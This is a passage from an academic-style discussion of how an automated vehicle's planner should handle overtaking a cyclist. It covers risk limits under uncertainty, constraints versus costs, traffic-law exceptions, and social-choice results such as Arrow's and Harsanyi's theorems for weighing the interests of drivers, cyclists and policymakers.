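A constraint against hitting a cyclist concerns an outcome, but the planner has to choose before the outcome is known. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* quotes a similar case from the philosopher Frank Jackson. A doctor can relieve a patient's skin complaint with drug A. One of drugs B and C would cure it completely and the other would kill him, but she can't tell which is which. She should give him A, even though she knows that one of the others would turn out better, because the right choice depends on the range of possible results as she sees it when she prescribes. Overtaking a cyclist can likewise be wrong because of the risk at the time, even if nobody gets hurt.

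Overtaking a cyclist always carries some risk of collision, and so does following one, since the cyclist may fall in front of the vehicle. Lee-Stronach's *Morality, Uncertainty* considers how an absolute prohibition could apply when every option carries risk. A prohibition that covers every act with any chance of violating it forbids everything, while one that covers only acts certain to violate it forbids practically nothing. The obvious remedy is a risk limit, such as forbidding any pass with a collision risk above one in a million.

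Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, argue that probability limits lead to contradictory advice. In their example, a skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and he can be stopped only by shooting him. Shooting him is permissible if he means to kill them and absolutely forbidden if he is innocent, but nobody can be sure which he is. A limit might allow the shot when the chance that he is innocent is at most 5 percent. If a second skier endangers another ten people, and each skier has an independent 4 percent chance of being innocent, the limit permits each shot. But the chance that at least one skier is innocent is 1 − 0.96², or 7.8 percent, so the limit forbids shooting both.

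The same problem arises on a larger scale with overtaking. If a fleet makes ten million passes, each with a collision risk of exactly one in a million, every pass is within the limit, but the expected number of collisions is ten and the chance of at least one is above 99.99 percent. To keep the fleet's total risk below one in a million, a manufacturer would need a limit of one in ten trillion per pass.

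The manoeuvres a risk limit allows also depend on whether it applies per pass, per cyclist or per fleet. If vehicles pass a commuting cyclist 5,000 times a year (20 times a day for 250 days), a collision risk of one in a million per pass adds up to about half a percent a year and 18 percent over forty years. Under a fleet limit, doubling the number of vehicles halves the risk allowed for each pass, so whether a vehicle may overtake depends on how many others the manufacturer has sold.

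### Replies to the argument from risk

One reply is that a series of acts differs morally from a single act with the same total risk. Shooting two skiers takes two decisions, and each pass involves a different cyclist and its own reasons. This reply works better for human drivers than for a manufacturer, whose single decision about the software covers all ten million passes. For the manufacturer, it is more natural to limit the total risk.

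Lee-Stronach proves that the difficulty arises for any constraint applied to each act in isolation. No such constraint can simultaneously cover every act, permit some risks, forbid others, and treat equivalent descriptions of the same conduct alike. A fixed limit also fails when every option exceeds it. If the vehicle must choose between a risk of 2 in a million and one of 200 in a million, a limit below both forbids both and gives no reason to prefer the smaller.

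Comparing the options avoids these failures, and Lee-Stronach offers two ways to compare them while keeping the constraint. The stricter way gives the constraint lexicographic priority over other goods, so the vehicle would always take the manoeuvre with the lowest collision risk. Two manoeuvres almost never carry exactly the same risk, so the passenger's time would almost never count. For example, the vehicle would follow for an hour to reduce the risk from 0.11 to 0.10 in a million.

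The more permissive way caps the value of other goods when they compete with the constraint, so that no amount of them can outweigh a violation that is certain to happen. Suppose hitting the cyclist has a cost of 1,000,000 and the value of saved time approaches but never reaches 1. A pass is then worth making only if the risk of a collision is below one in a million, however long the delay. If the cap is 500,000 instead, saved time still can't justify a certain collision, but enough of it could justify a risk of almost one half. The cap divided by the cost of a collision is the largest risk that any delay can justify, so someone still has to choose a limit.

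Lee-Stronach defends both rules by arguing that the value of a good can depend on what else the agent does. On this view, ten minutes saved by endangering a cyclist are worth less than ten minutes saved on an empty road, and perhaps nothing. That explains why a trade-off might be wrong even when the benefits add up to more than the harms, though a consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, will reply that the passenger arrives just as early either way.

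Engineers have their own version of the limit. A chance constraint, a device that Abraham Charnes and William Cooper introduced into optimisation in the 1950s, requires the probability of breaking some condition to stay below a chosen number:

probability(collision) ≤ δ

In simple cases the planner can turn this into a safety margin. Suppose errors in the predicted gap to the cyclist follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 20 cm. On the 7 m road, where half a metre of gap is available within the lane, the limits work out as follows:

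| Risk limit for one pass | Gap needed | Distance over the line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.62 m | 0.12 m |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.95 m | 0.45 m |
| 1 in 10 trillion | 1.47 m | 0.97 m |

Making the limit ten billion times stricter requires only another 85 cm. But the last row deserves little trust because it depends on the normal curve holding for errors so rare that nobody has observed them. A measurement error of 20 cm does not account for a cyclist swerving around a pothole.

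Smith and Jackson's problem also arises within a single manoeuvre. If a pass lasts five seconds and the planner applies a limit of one in a million to each tenth of a second, the whole pass may carry a risk of up to 50 in a million. The standard remedy is to set a total for the manoeuvre and divide it among the steps, since the chance that something goes wrong can't exceed the sum of the chances at each step. This limits the risk of the whole pass but doesn't determine what δ should be.

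### Duties and outcomes in a controller

J. Christian Gerdes and Sarah Thornton at Stanford matched consequentialism with costs and deontology with constraints in *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016). Thornton, Pan and colleagues applied this idea to controller design in *Incorporating Ethical Considerations Into Automated Vehicle Control* (2017), treating duties as constraints and outcomes as costs.

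Gerdes and Thornton start from a controller that minimises

J = C1·Σ e(i)² + C2·Σ |δ(i+1) − δ(i)|

where e is the distance from the desired path at each moment, δ here is the steering angle, and C1 and C2 are weights. Staying on the path and steering gently are matters of degree, and a designer can reasonably give up some of one for the other.

They make collision avoidance a constraint, partly because very unequal weights can cause numerical instability, which can lead to abrupt or extreme steering. They also think that a weight hides the real priority, because the vehicle should avoid a pedestrian however sharply it has to turn. They constrain collisions rather than injuries because injuries are hard to predict from the vehicle's sensor data. Minimising expected injury could also have perverse effects. In an example they take from the engineer Noah Goodall, a vehicle steers towards a motorcyclist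 with a helmet because he is more likely to survive.

One controller design gives priority to avoiding collisions with pedestrians and cyclists, then other vehicles, then objects. When no manoeuvre satisfies every constraint, the controller replaces the constraints with very high costs weighted by that ranking. The design is therefore deontological when all the constraints can be met and consequentialist otherwise.

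Gerdes and Thornton treated traffic law as a cost. They observed that drivers roll through stop signs, exceed the speed limit slightly and cross double yellow lines to get round parked cars, and concluded that people balance the law against other aims. They worried that if automated vehicles followed the law more strictly than people do, traffic would flow less well and the public would be slower to accept the vehicles, though they found the idea of programming a machine to bend the law "somewhat unsettling". In their simulation of a blocked lane, a vehicle with hard lane boundaries stopped behind the obstacle and blocked the traffic behind it. A vehicle with soft boundaries drove round the obstacle, using the other lane in a passing zone or the shoulder where the oncoming lane was too hazardous.

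Thornton (2018), in *Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations*, tested such choices on a real vehicle on an obstructed road with a double yellow line. Thornton uses virtue ethics to guide the relative weights, by considering what a good person in a given role would do. In the earlier chapter, an automated taxi might give more weight to its passengers' comfort, and an ambulance might leave everyone more room.

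### The cyclist, the line and the passenger's time

For the cyclist's safety, the arguments favour combining a limit on risk with a cost for any risk below it. If there is only a limit, nothing in the objective makes the vehicle leave more room than the limit requires, even when the extra room has no drawback. If there is only a cost, a long enough delay can justify any risk. A consequentialist can fairly object that, with a limit of one in a million, the combination still rules out a risk of 1.1 in a million that would save an hour but may allow a risk of 0.9 in a million to save a minute. Defenders of the limit have to accept that oddity in order to give the cyclist a guarantee. The objective also needs a penalty for exceeding the limit, because in some emergencies no manoeuvre can meet it.

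Other people's safety limits what the vehicle may do for the cyclist. Lawlor (2021), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, argues that a vehicle should not swerve to avoid someone in its path if swerving imposes risks on others, even if swerving would reduce casualties. D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues (2022), in *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles*, similarly hold that a vehicle may not breach its duty of care to one road user to resolve a conflict with another. Lawlor's principle needs to allow small risks to others, because otherwise it would rule out almost every swerve.

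The sharpest disagreement is about traffic law, and Gerdes has argued both sides. The 2022 paper he co-wrote treats explicit traffic rules as binding unless a vehicle must break one to avoid an imminent collision. D'Amato and colleagues point out that the law allows this exception through the defence of necessity but offers no comparable defence for saving time. They add that legislators can change traffic more effectively if vehicles obey the rules as written. A developer who thinks a rule is pointless should raise it with the regulator. In an interview for Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars*, Gerdes also rejected the argument that automated vehicles should speed because humans do.

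In *Coordinated Control Design for Ethical Maneuvering of Autonomous Vehicles*, Németh (2023) argues from Protestant ethics for a stricter position. On this view, a machine shows what theologians call hubris if it breaks rules that bind humans because it calculates that it knows better. Németh's controller may not drive onto the pavement, even when the pavement is empty and using it would help avoid a collision. If no permitted path exists, the vehicle brakes as hard as it can without changing direction, so that people nearby can predict where it will go.

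For the slow cyclist, the 2022 position seems better. Widespread rule-breaking shows that drivers treat some rules as costs, but it doesn't show that they are right to. The double line also gives information about the road that the vehicle may not have. But the 2016 chapter makes a fair point about rules that fit a situation badly, as when a parked van blocks a lane for hours. D'Amato and colleagues partly address this by letting the vehicle use judgement where the wording of the law requires it, for instance about what counts as an obstruction. A ban that rules out delay, but not danger, as a reason to cross the line comes close to their position, and it keeps the vehicle behind the cyclist until the line ends.

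The passenger's time is the clearest candidate for a cost, because it is lost in small amounts and a minute lost on one road can be made up on another. Németh treats it this way, with a term that grows as the vehicle falls further below the speed limit. The Delft group's supervision framework, described by Suryana and colleagues, instead requires a minimum score for every stakeholder, including the driver. This prevents the planner from always sacrificing the passenger's time to everything else. On a long enough double line, though, the planner can't meet both the driver's minimum and the policymaker's, so it must again rank or weigh them.

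Delay can also endanger a passenger's life. D'Amato and colleagues quote a California judge who wrote, in a case about reckless driving on the way to a hospital, that no citizen can be expected to "bleed to death at the altar of the Vehicle Code". The injured passenger's interest is in staying alive, so it belongs with safety. A planner given only the passenger's desired arrival time cannot distinguish that journey from one where the passenger is late for a meeting.

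## Whether different people's interests can be added up

The least a planner could know about its stakeholders is how each of them ranks the options. Leave out the medium-gap pass, and suppose they rank the other three like this:

| Stakeholder | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policymaker | Follow | Pass close | Pass wide |
| Driver | Pass close | Pass wide | Follow |
| Cyclist | Pass wide | Follow | Pass close |

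When an automated vehicle overtakes a cyclist, the policymaker wants it to cross the lane line as little as possible. The driver, meaning the person in the driver's seat whether or not they are steering, wants to get past with the smallest swerve. The cyclist would rather have a car stay behind than pass closely.

If the three vote on each pair of manoeuvres, the majority preferences form a cycle. The policymaker and the cyclist prefer following to the close pass, the policymaker and the driver prefer the close pass to the wide one, and the driver and the cyclist prefer the wide pass to following. Whichever manoeuvre the vehicle chooses, two of the three would prefer another. If the planner held the votes one after another and kept the winner each time, the option left out of the first vote would always win, so an engineer could determine the manoeuvre by setting the order of the votes.

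The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. His contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda proposed counting points instead. With three points for a first place, two for a second and one for a third, all three options here tie at six. But suppose the cyclist comes to dislike being followed more than being passed close. The close pass then rises to seven points while the wide pass stays at six. The vehicle therefore passes close, although the cyclist still prefers the wide pass and nobody has changed their mind about which pass is better.

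Kenneth Arrow, an economist, proved in 1951 that every method based on rankings has some fault of this kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives the conditions he wanted a method to meet:

- It works for any combination of individual rankings.
- It always produces a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- If everyone strictly prefers one option to another, so does the result.
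- There is no dictator, meaning a person whose strict preferences the result always follows.
- How the result ranks two options depends only on how people rank those two.

With three or more options, no method meets all five. Majority voting breaks the second condition and Borda's points break the fifth.

Dropping the first condition helps if people's preferences have enough structure. The options can be ordered by how far they take the vehicle over the line: follow, close, wide. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that if each person has a favourite option in such an order and likes the others less the further they lie from it in either direction, an odd number of voters never produces a cycle, and the middle voter's favourite wins. The cyclist in the table doesn't fit this pattern, because they prefer both ends to the middle. If the cyclist ranked following last, the pattern would hold and the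 close pass, the driver's favourite, would win.

Weakening the second condition helps less. Allan Gibbard showed that if strict preferences must be consistent but ties need not be, the methods that still meet all the conditions give every member of some group a veto. If that group includes all three stakeholders, every comparison in the table is a tie.

### Criteria in place of voters

The same problem can arise without an election, because the table could equally describe one engineer who ranks the options by the planner's three criteria of legality, time and safety. If she prefers whichever option is better on two of the three, her preferences form a cycle. Kenneth May used this in 1954 to explain the cycles that experimenters had found in individual people's choices, and Arrow and Hervé Raynaud applied the framework to industrial decisions in a 1986 book.

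Engineers disagree about whether Arrow's theorem applies to design. Scott and Antonsson (1999), in *Arrow's Theorem and Engineering Design Decision Making*, argue that it applies only indirectly. Franssen replied in 2005 that it applies in full, and that the usual scoring methods only seem to escape it because they solve a different problem, deriving weights from an overall ranking that the designer already has. Weights would be a convenient way to record how an automated vehicle should rank its options whenever it is behind a cyclist, but nobody has such a ranking to start from.

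The philosopher Susan Hurley had a different objection to transferring Arrow's theorem from people to criteria. She argued that a person's preferences can change but a criterion can rank given options in only one way, so a method need not handle every possible ranking. This is right for a single road, but a planner applies one formula on thousands of roads, and the safest option on one may be the most dangerous on the next. If "follow", "close" and "wide" are labels for different manoeuvres on different roads, many combinations of rankings occur. The standard reading of Arrow instead keeps the options fixed and varies the preferences, and the Stanford Encyclopedia entry advises against treating options as labels because some later theory makes no sense under that reading.

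The theorem also has versions for a single set of rankings, but they need a stronger condition. Two pairs of options must get the same treatment whenever people rank them in the same pattern. For example, one pass might save the driver a minute and startle the cyclist, while another saves the driver a minute and injures the cyclist. In both cases the driver prefers passing to following and the cyclist prefers the reverse, so the condition requires the same verdict, which no sensible designer would accept.

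### What richer information adds

Both examples suggest that rankings leave out too much. Arrow left out strength of preference on purpose, because he thought a person's utility, the number that measures how good an option is for that person, was "a psychic magnitude in his mind" that one could not sensibly add to another person's.

Amartya Sen reworked Arrow's framework in 1970 so that each person contributes utilities instead of a ranking. He found that this removes the impossibility only if the utilities are comparable between people, so that one person's gain can be measured against another's loss. Measuring clearance to the centimetre and delay to the second therefore doesn't settle the trade-off between them until someone specifies how a cyclist's fright compares with a minute of the driver's time.

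Different rules need different comparisons. Suppose following costs the driver 6 and the cyclist 1, while passing costs the driver 3 and the cyclist 5. The sum of the costs favours following. Maximin, the rule of making the worst-off person as well off as possible, favours passing, because its largest cost is 5 and not 6. The two rules react differently when the scales change:

| Costs (driver, cyclist) | Follow | Pass | Lower sum | Lower maximum |
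|---|---|---|---|---|
| As given | (6, 1) | (3, 5) | Follow, 7 to 8 | Pass, 5 to 6 |
| Add 4 to the cyclist's costs | (6, 5) | (3, 9) | Follow, 11 to 12 | Follow, 6 to 9 |
| Square everyone's costs | (36, 1) | (9, 25) | Pass, 34 to 37 | Pass, 25 to 36 |

A weighted sum requires comparable units, so we must be able to say how much a point on the cyclist's scale counts against a point on the driver's. It doesn't matter where each scale starts, because adding 4 to the cyclist's costs under two plans raises both plans' totals equally. Maximin requires comparable levels because it depends on which person is worse off, so moving the start of one scale can change which plan it selects. It doesn't require comparable units, since squaring everyone's costs doesn't change who is worse off.

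Some comparisons between people's interests are easy. A given risk of a broken leg presumably matters as much to a pedestrian as to a cyclist, and a cyclist who is run over is worse off than a driver who is late. It is much harder to say whether a nervous cyclist is worse off than a driver who misses a meeting. Neither kind of comparison means much for policymakers, even if there are reasons to count them as stakeholders, because their lives don't go worse when a vehicle is a metre over a road marking.

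Grades are a halfway house. Suppose the stakeholders grade each option from terrible through poor, acceptable and good to excellent:

| Option | Policymaker | Driver | Cyclist | Middle grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | Excellent | Poor | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Pass close | Poor | Excellent | Terrible | Poor |
| Pass wide | Terrible | Good | Excellent | Good |

These grades agree with the rankings that produced the cycle, but the median grades put the options in order, with the wide pass first. Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki showed in 2007 that grading avoids Arrow's theorem in this way without measuring strength of preference. But everyone has to mean the same thing by "good". If people can set their own standard for each grade, the grades carry no more information than the rankings did, and a closely related theorem applies.

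### Harsanyi's theorem

The best-known argument for adding utilities, published by the economist John Harsanyi in 1955, relies on how people rank gambles. If someone's preferences between gambles meet the axioms of expected utility theory, a set of consistency conditions from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, then each outcome can be assigned a utility so that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher average utility. For example, if a driver is indifferent between a certain delay of 6 minutes and an even chance of 0 or 10 minutes, the utility of a 6-minute delay is halfway between the utilities of no delay and a 10-minute delay. The zero and unit of the utility scale are arbitrary, as they are in Celsius and Fahrenheit.

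Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, lists three assumptions. Each individual's ranking of gambles obeys the axioms. So does the overall ranking, which here would be the planner's. And if a gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and better overall if it is also better for someone. It follows that the planner's utility W has the form

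W = a1·U1 + a2·U2 + … + an·Un + b

where U1 to Un are the individuals' utilities and the weights can all be positive. Mongin (1994) states the result in one line: the moral observer's utility is affine in the individuals' utilities, meaning a weighted sum plus a constant.

The proof, in outline, starts from the third assumption, which makes the planner indifferent whenever everyone else is. W can therefore depend only on the individual utilities. If a fair coin decides between two gambles, each individual's utility for the toss is the average of their utilities for the two gambles, and the same is true of the planner. A biased coin gives weighted averages instead. The function that turns individual utilities into W must preserve all these averages, and only a weighted sum plus a constant does that.

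This result strongly restricts the form of the objective, ruling out summing squared utilities, multiplying utilities together, or considering only the smallest utility. On Harsanyi's assumptions, it is also correct that the weighted sum never ranks waiting for the wider stretch first in the earlier example, since a coin toss between the other two options is better on average for both sides.

Peter Diamond objected in 1967 to applying the expected-utility axioms to the overall ranking. Suppose one manoeuvre suits only the driver, another suits only the cyclist, and the planner ranks them equally. The axioms then require it to rank a coin toss between the two no higher than either one, although the toss gives both people a chance and seems fairer.

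Harsanyi's theorem does not determine the weights. A weight has meaning only once the units of utility are fixed, just as a weight on delay depends on whether delay is measured in minutes or seconds. Harsanyi writes the result as an unweighted sum by choosing utility scales that make the weights equal. Suppose that, for the vehicle behind the cyclist, the driver's utility is 0 for following and 1 for passing, and the cyclist's is the reverse. A planner that gives the driver more weight will pass and one that gives the cyclist more weight will follow, but both satisfy all of Harsanyi's assumptions.

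Sen and John Weymark also objected to what the theorem adds up. Weymark (2005) argues in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* that expected utility theory is ordinal, so it concerns only which gambles people prefer, while utilitarianism needs a measure of how much better off they are. The driver above may value a 6-minute delay as he does because he hates uncertainty, not because it does him half the harm of a 10-minute delay. If the harm is proportional to the delay, 6 minutes does 60 percent of the harm of 10, and a sum of harms can favour a different manoeuvre from a sum of utilities.

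The planner also doesn't have to use the numbers whose averages match people's choices. Raising ten to the power of each utility gives numbers that rank the outcomes in the same order, but with them Harsanyi's sum becomes a product. On this view, he proved only that the overall ranking can be written as a sum.

Greaves defends Harsanyi by arguing that, before decision theory, nobody had settled what it meant for one improvement in well-being to be twice another, so there was no established scale for him to get wrong. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) also defend him, in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*. They start with an observer who already adds up well-being for outcomes without risk, and assume that this observer's ranking extends to gambles in a way that meets Harsanyi's conditions. Under some technical assumptions, the well-being numbers must then be von Neumann–Morgenstern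 utilities. All three authors acknowledge that neither defence yields equal weights.

This dispute matters when an engineer decides what to ask people. The theorem covers only what a cyclist's choices between gambles measure, and asking how bad a close pass feels may measure something else.

### When people also disagree about the risks

Harsanyi's gambles have known odds. On the road, people disagree about the odds too. Suppose the vehicle can pass at a lay-by halfway to the village, or it can carry on to the next bend, pass there if the line turns dashed, and otherwise follow the cyclist all the way. This cyclist hates being passed on the open road. The utilities are:

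| Outcome | Driver | Cyclist |
|---|---|---|
| Pass after the bend | 10 | 0 |
| Pass at the lay-by | 6 | 6 |
| Follow to the village | 0 | 10 |

The driver is 80 percent sure that the line turns dashed, and the cyclist is 80 percent sure that it doesn't. Each therefore expects 8 from carrying on, and both prefer it to the lay-by. But only one of them can be right, so carrying on has an expected total of 10 whatever single probability the planner uses, while the lay-by has a total of 12. A planner that weights the two people equally therefore chooses the lay-by, against both their wishes.

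Two people can agree on a choice for opposite reasons, which Mongin (2015) calls spurious unanimity in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) illustrate it with a duel in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*. Each of two gentlemen values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and losing at −5. Both want to fight because each is at least 85 percent sure that he will win.

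Choosing better weights does not remove the conflict. In *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) required a group's probabilities to depend only on its members' probabilities, and its values only on their values. They also required the group to accept any probability on which all members agree, and never to choose an option when everyone prefers another. They proved that the group must then take its probabilities from a single member. Mongin's *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts* reports similar results without requiring beliefs and values to be combined separately. Weaker forms of the unanimity condition lead to a dictator, and the strong form leads to a contradiction unless people share either their probabilities or their values. Some combinations become possible without the technical assumptions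 behind these results.

Most writers relax the requirement that the group follow every unanimous preference. Gilboa and colleagues apply it only to preferences between gambles whose odds everyone agrees on. They prove that the group's utility is then a weighted sum of individual utilities, as in Harsanyi, and that the probabilities it assigns to events are weighted averages of individual probabilities.

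Even agreement about probabilities can mislead. Mongin describes an urn with many black balls and a few white ones, from which two people each draw a ball, replace it, and keep the result to themselves. Each then says whether the number of white balls drawn is more likely odd or even. A person who has drawn a white ball says odd, since the other ball was probably black. If both say odd, an observer can infer that both drew white, so the number is even. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) raises this difficulty against the restricted condition, which still requires the group to follow its members' agreement when that agreement rests on different private information. Averaging probabilities also fits badly with learning from new evidence. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, proves that a group which also updates its beliefs correctly has to combine values by a weighted sum but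 probabilities geometrically, by multiplying them.

A planner can avoid much of this problem by using its own estimate of the risk for everybody. That seems reasonable for collisions, since people are better authorities on what they want than on what will happen. But the sum then reflects only the manufacturer's beliefs about risk, and a cyclist who thinks passing is more dangerous than the software estimates has no way to include that judgment.

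### Rescaling everyone to the same range

One could try to derive the weights from the principle of treating people equally. A common method gives each person's best available option a cost of 0 and the worst a cost of 1, then adds the results. Economists call the version with equal weights relative utilitarianism.

Take two options with costs for the driver's delay and the cyclist's risk, X at (0, 5) and Y at (8, 0), and weights of 0.6 and 0.4. After rescaling, X is (0, 1) and costs 0.4, while Y is (1, 0) and costs 0.6. X wins. Now add an option Z at (20, 5), which is slower than X and no safer:

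| Option | Original costs | Rescaled without Z | Weighted cost | Rescaled with Z | Weighted cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | (0, 5) | (0, 1) | 0.40 | (0, 1) | 0.40 |
| Y | (8, 0) | (1, 0) | 0.60 | (0.4, 0) | 0.24 |
| Z | (20, 5) | – | – | (1, 1) | 1.00 |

Y now wins. Z cannot win itself, but it widens the delay scale, so Y's delay of 8 counts for less. Any other losing option with a delay above 12 would have the same effect. Arrow had noticed this sensitivity by 1951, according to *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024). It is a practical problem for a planner that generates a new batch of trajectories every fraction of a second, because the vehicle's choice between two good trajectories could depend on how bad the worst one in the batch is.

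There are several ways to address this reversal. The measure in *Quantifying Inefficiency* sets the range from the Pareto-optimal options alone, so Z no longer affects it. But a Pareto-optimal option can cause the same reversal. If Y carried a risk of 1, a new option with no risk and a delay of 20 would be Pareto-optimal, and adding it would again switch the choice from X to Y. *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) instead weakens Arrow's fifth condition so that it covers only redundant options. Roughly, an option is redundant if everyone finds it equivalent to some gamble among the others. Adding such an option never widens the range of anyone's scale.

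*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* argues for giving everyone's utilities the same variance, because this most plausibly gives each person an equal say. But if the planner computes the variance over the options at hand, X still loses to Y when Z is included, with a cost of about 0.85 against about 0.58. A forum post called *Intertheoretic utility comparison* notes that no normalisation that respects unanimity and has no dictator can ignore irrelevant options or prevent people from gaining by lying about their preferences.

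Fixing the range in advance, say at 0 to 20 minutes on every road, makes the choice between X and Y independent of Z. But dividing by 20 then puts a hidden weight on time, as any other divisor would. Equal ranges also face a moral objection. If the worst that can happen to the driver is losing a minute and the worst that can happen to the cyclist is death, a 0–1 scale treats the two losses as equal.

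Rescaling people's weights instead of their scores requires a similar choice. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation with Human Values*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) asked each participant about 40 questions to learn how they weigh outcomes such as deaths on the waiting list. Only the ratios between a person's weights matter, so the weights need a standard size. The researchers use two standards, making either the weights or their squares add up to 1.

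Each person's weights on safety and time can be scaled so that the weights add up to 1 or so that their squares do. The choice doesn't affect how one person ranks the options, but it can change the relative weights when people are averaged. Suppose one person cares only about safety and another cares equally about safety and time. If each person's weights add up to 1, the averages are 0.75 for safety and 0.25 for time, a ratio of 3. If the squares add up to 1, the averages are about 0.85 and 0.35, a ratio of 2.4. A manoeuvre that gains between 2.4 and 3 units of time for each unit of safety lost would therefore pass under the second convention and fail under the first.

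### Sums, products and the worst-off

One rule avoids the problem of units altogether. The Nash product, from John Nash's theory of bargaining, multiplies people's gains over a fallback, which is what each would get if they reached no agreement. With invented gains, it can disagree with both the sum and maximin:

| Option | Driver's gain | Cyclist's gain | Sum | Product | Smaller gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
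| Pass now | 10 | 1 | 11 | 10 | 1 |
| Pass after the bend | 7 | 3 | 10 | 21 | 3 |
| Pass at the lay-by | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 4 |

Passing now has the highest sum, passing after the bend has the highest product, and the lay-by is the maximin choice. Doubling the cyclist's scale doubles every product, so passing after the bend still has the highest product, but it now also has the highest sum and becomes the maximin choice. The product depends on proportional changes, so halving one person's gain raises it only if the other person's gain more than doubles.

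The product requires a fallback, the outcome without an agreement, from which to measure each person's gains, but it doesn't require a common unit. If the cyclist's fallback is 5 points worse, the cyclist's gains become 6, 8 and 9, the products become 60, 56 and 36, and the vehicle passes now. The cyclist gets the worst of the three options because their fallback is so bad. Bargaining between people who can walk away works this way, but a cyclist doesn't lose a claim to room because the fallback is a car squeezing past at speed. A designer who wants a fair result has to choose a fair fallback first, such as the treatment each person is legally entitled to.

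Neither the product nor maximin satisfies all of Harsanyi's assumptions. Suppose the lay-by gives both people 4, and a coin toss gives one of them 10 and the other nothing. Each expects 5 from the toss, so both prefer it. A planner that scores each outcome by the product of the two gains or by the smaller gain, and then averages the scores, gives the toss 0 and chooses the lay-by. Harsanyi would call that a mistake. Someone who cares about equality will answer that overruling both people is justified because the toss is certain to leave one of them with nothing.

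The philosopher John Rawls defended maximin by arguing that people choosing principles for society without knowing their own place in it would protect the worst-off. Maximin is attractive for severe harms, and some planners apply it to collision risk. But it goes too far when applied to all interests together, because if the cyclist is the worst-off person in nearly every encounter, maximin accepts any delay to make the cyclist slightly better off, as a strict priority for the cyclist would. A sum is better suited to delay, because a driver can make up lost minutes on another road, which isn't possible with a cyclist's serious injury.

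## Whose priorities count and who sets the weights

Any rule for combining people's interests must specify whose interests to include. Seth Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, splits the design of an AI that follows society's views into three decisions: whose views to include (standing), how to find out what those views are (measurement), and how to combine them into a single view (aggregation). Baum argues that designers can't leave these decisions to the system itself, because any procedure for choosing participants must already have some participants. For example, women in the United States first got the vote when men voted to give it to them.

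Measuring people's priorities is no easier than aggregating them, which has its own theorems, such as Arrow's and Harsanyi's. Baum imagines an environmentalist who drives fast. A vehicle that learns from her driving will hurry, while one that asks her how it should drive will save energy, and either could arguably be following her real view. *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* (Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues, 2019) reports seven studies of crash dilemmas, which found that people's moral choices also shifted with the perspective they pictured themselves in and with whether they decided intuitively.

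### Who is missing from the list

The Delft list for the cyclist case has a policymaker, a driver and a cyclist, and Suryana and colleagues gave each one reason and a third of the weight. They chose these three to illustrate a conflict and note that the method can include more stakeholders, but they don't say which weights would be ethically right.

If a vehicle learns its priorities only from its occupants, the other people affected by its driving on that road have no standing. Someone may be coming the other way, beyond the bend. If the vehicle stays back, the drivers behind will have to pass both it and the cyclist. A pedestrian on the far verge gets less room when the vehicle gives the cyclist more, and residents have to turn out of their driveways into whatever traffic the rule produces. Baum also includes people who will never see the road, including future generations, because the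 vehicles' energy use affects them. He cites a study in which the programming of automated vehicles changed their energy use per mile by 13 percent.

Most of these people matter to only some of the planner's decisions, so it doesn't need a list of everyone, which would be useless to it. If the options are equally good for someone, that person's interest cannot affect the choice. Residents who want quiet should count when the planner chooses the vehicle's route and speed, but probably not when it chooses whether to pass the cyclist before or after the bend. The oncoming driver is harder to leave out of the passing decision, because the options differ a great deal for them.

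Baum uses "standing" to mean having one's views included, which is more than having one's interests counted. In the Delft simulation, the cyclist has a third of the weight, but an engineer wrote the formula for what cyclists want. Suryana and colleagues interviewed 18 experts, whom they chose for their knowledge of automated vehicles, not because they cycle or live beside a rural road.

### Roles or persons

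Suppose the vehicle is a minibus with ten passengers. If each role gets equal weight, the ten passengers together count as much as the cyclist, just as a single passenger would. If each person gets equal weight, they count ten times as much as a single passenger, and a delay that didn't justify passing the cyclist under role weighting may now justify it.

Counting the people affected can also reverse a decision about lives. In an example from *The Ethical Knob* (Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor, 2017), swerving has an expected loss of 0.30 per passenger, and staying on course has an expected loss of 0.36 per person outside the vehicle. With one passenger and one person outside, the vehicle swerves. With four passengers and two people outside, it stays on course, because the total expected loss is 1.2 for swerving and 0.72 for staying on course.

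Counting each person equally seems right when the harms are of the same kind, since two broken legs are worse than one. But cyclists are usually outnumbered, so small delays to many people can add up to outweigh one cyclist's safety. Giving each role equal weight, however many people are in it, protects cyclists from this, but it treats a passenger on a full bus as worth less than a passenger in a taxi. Limiting the risk to each cyclist protects them more directly, and within that limit the planner can count every passenger.

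People also change roles, and a passenger who is running late now may cycle home later. This is a reason not to give anyone a permanent weight as "a cyclist" or "a driver", but it doesn't determine how much each role should count while someone is in it.

### Whether the policymaker is a stakeholder

Baum and Slavkovik, in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, distinguish combining moral considerations from combining the preferences of different people. The Delft list does both, because the cyclist is a person with a stake in the outcome and the policymaker represents a value, legality.

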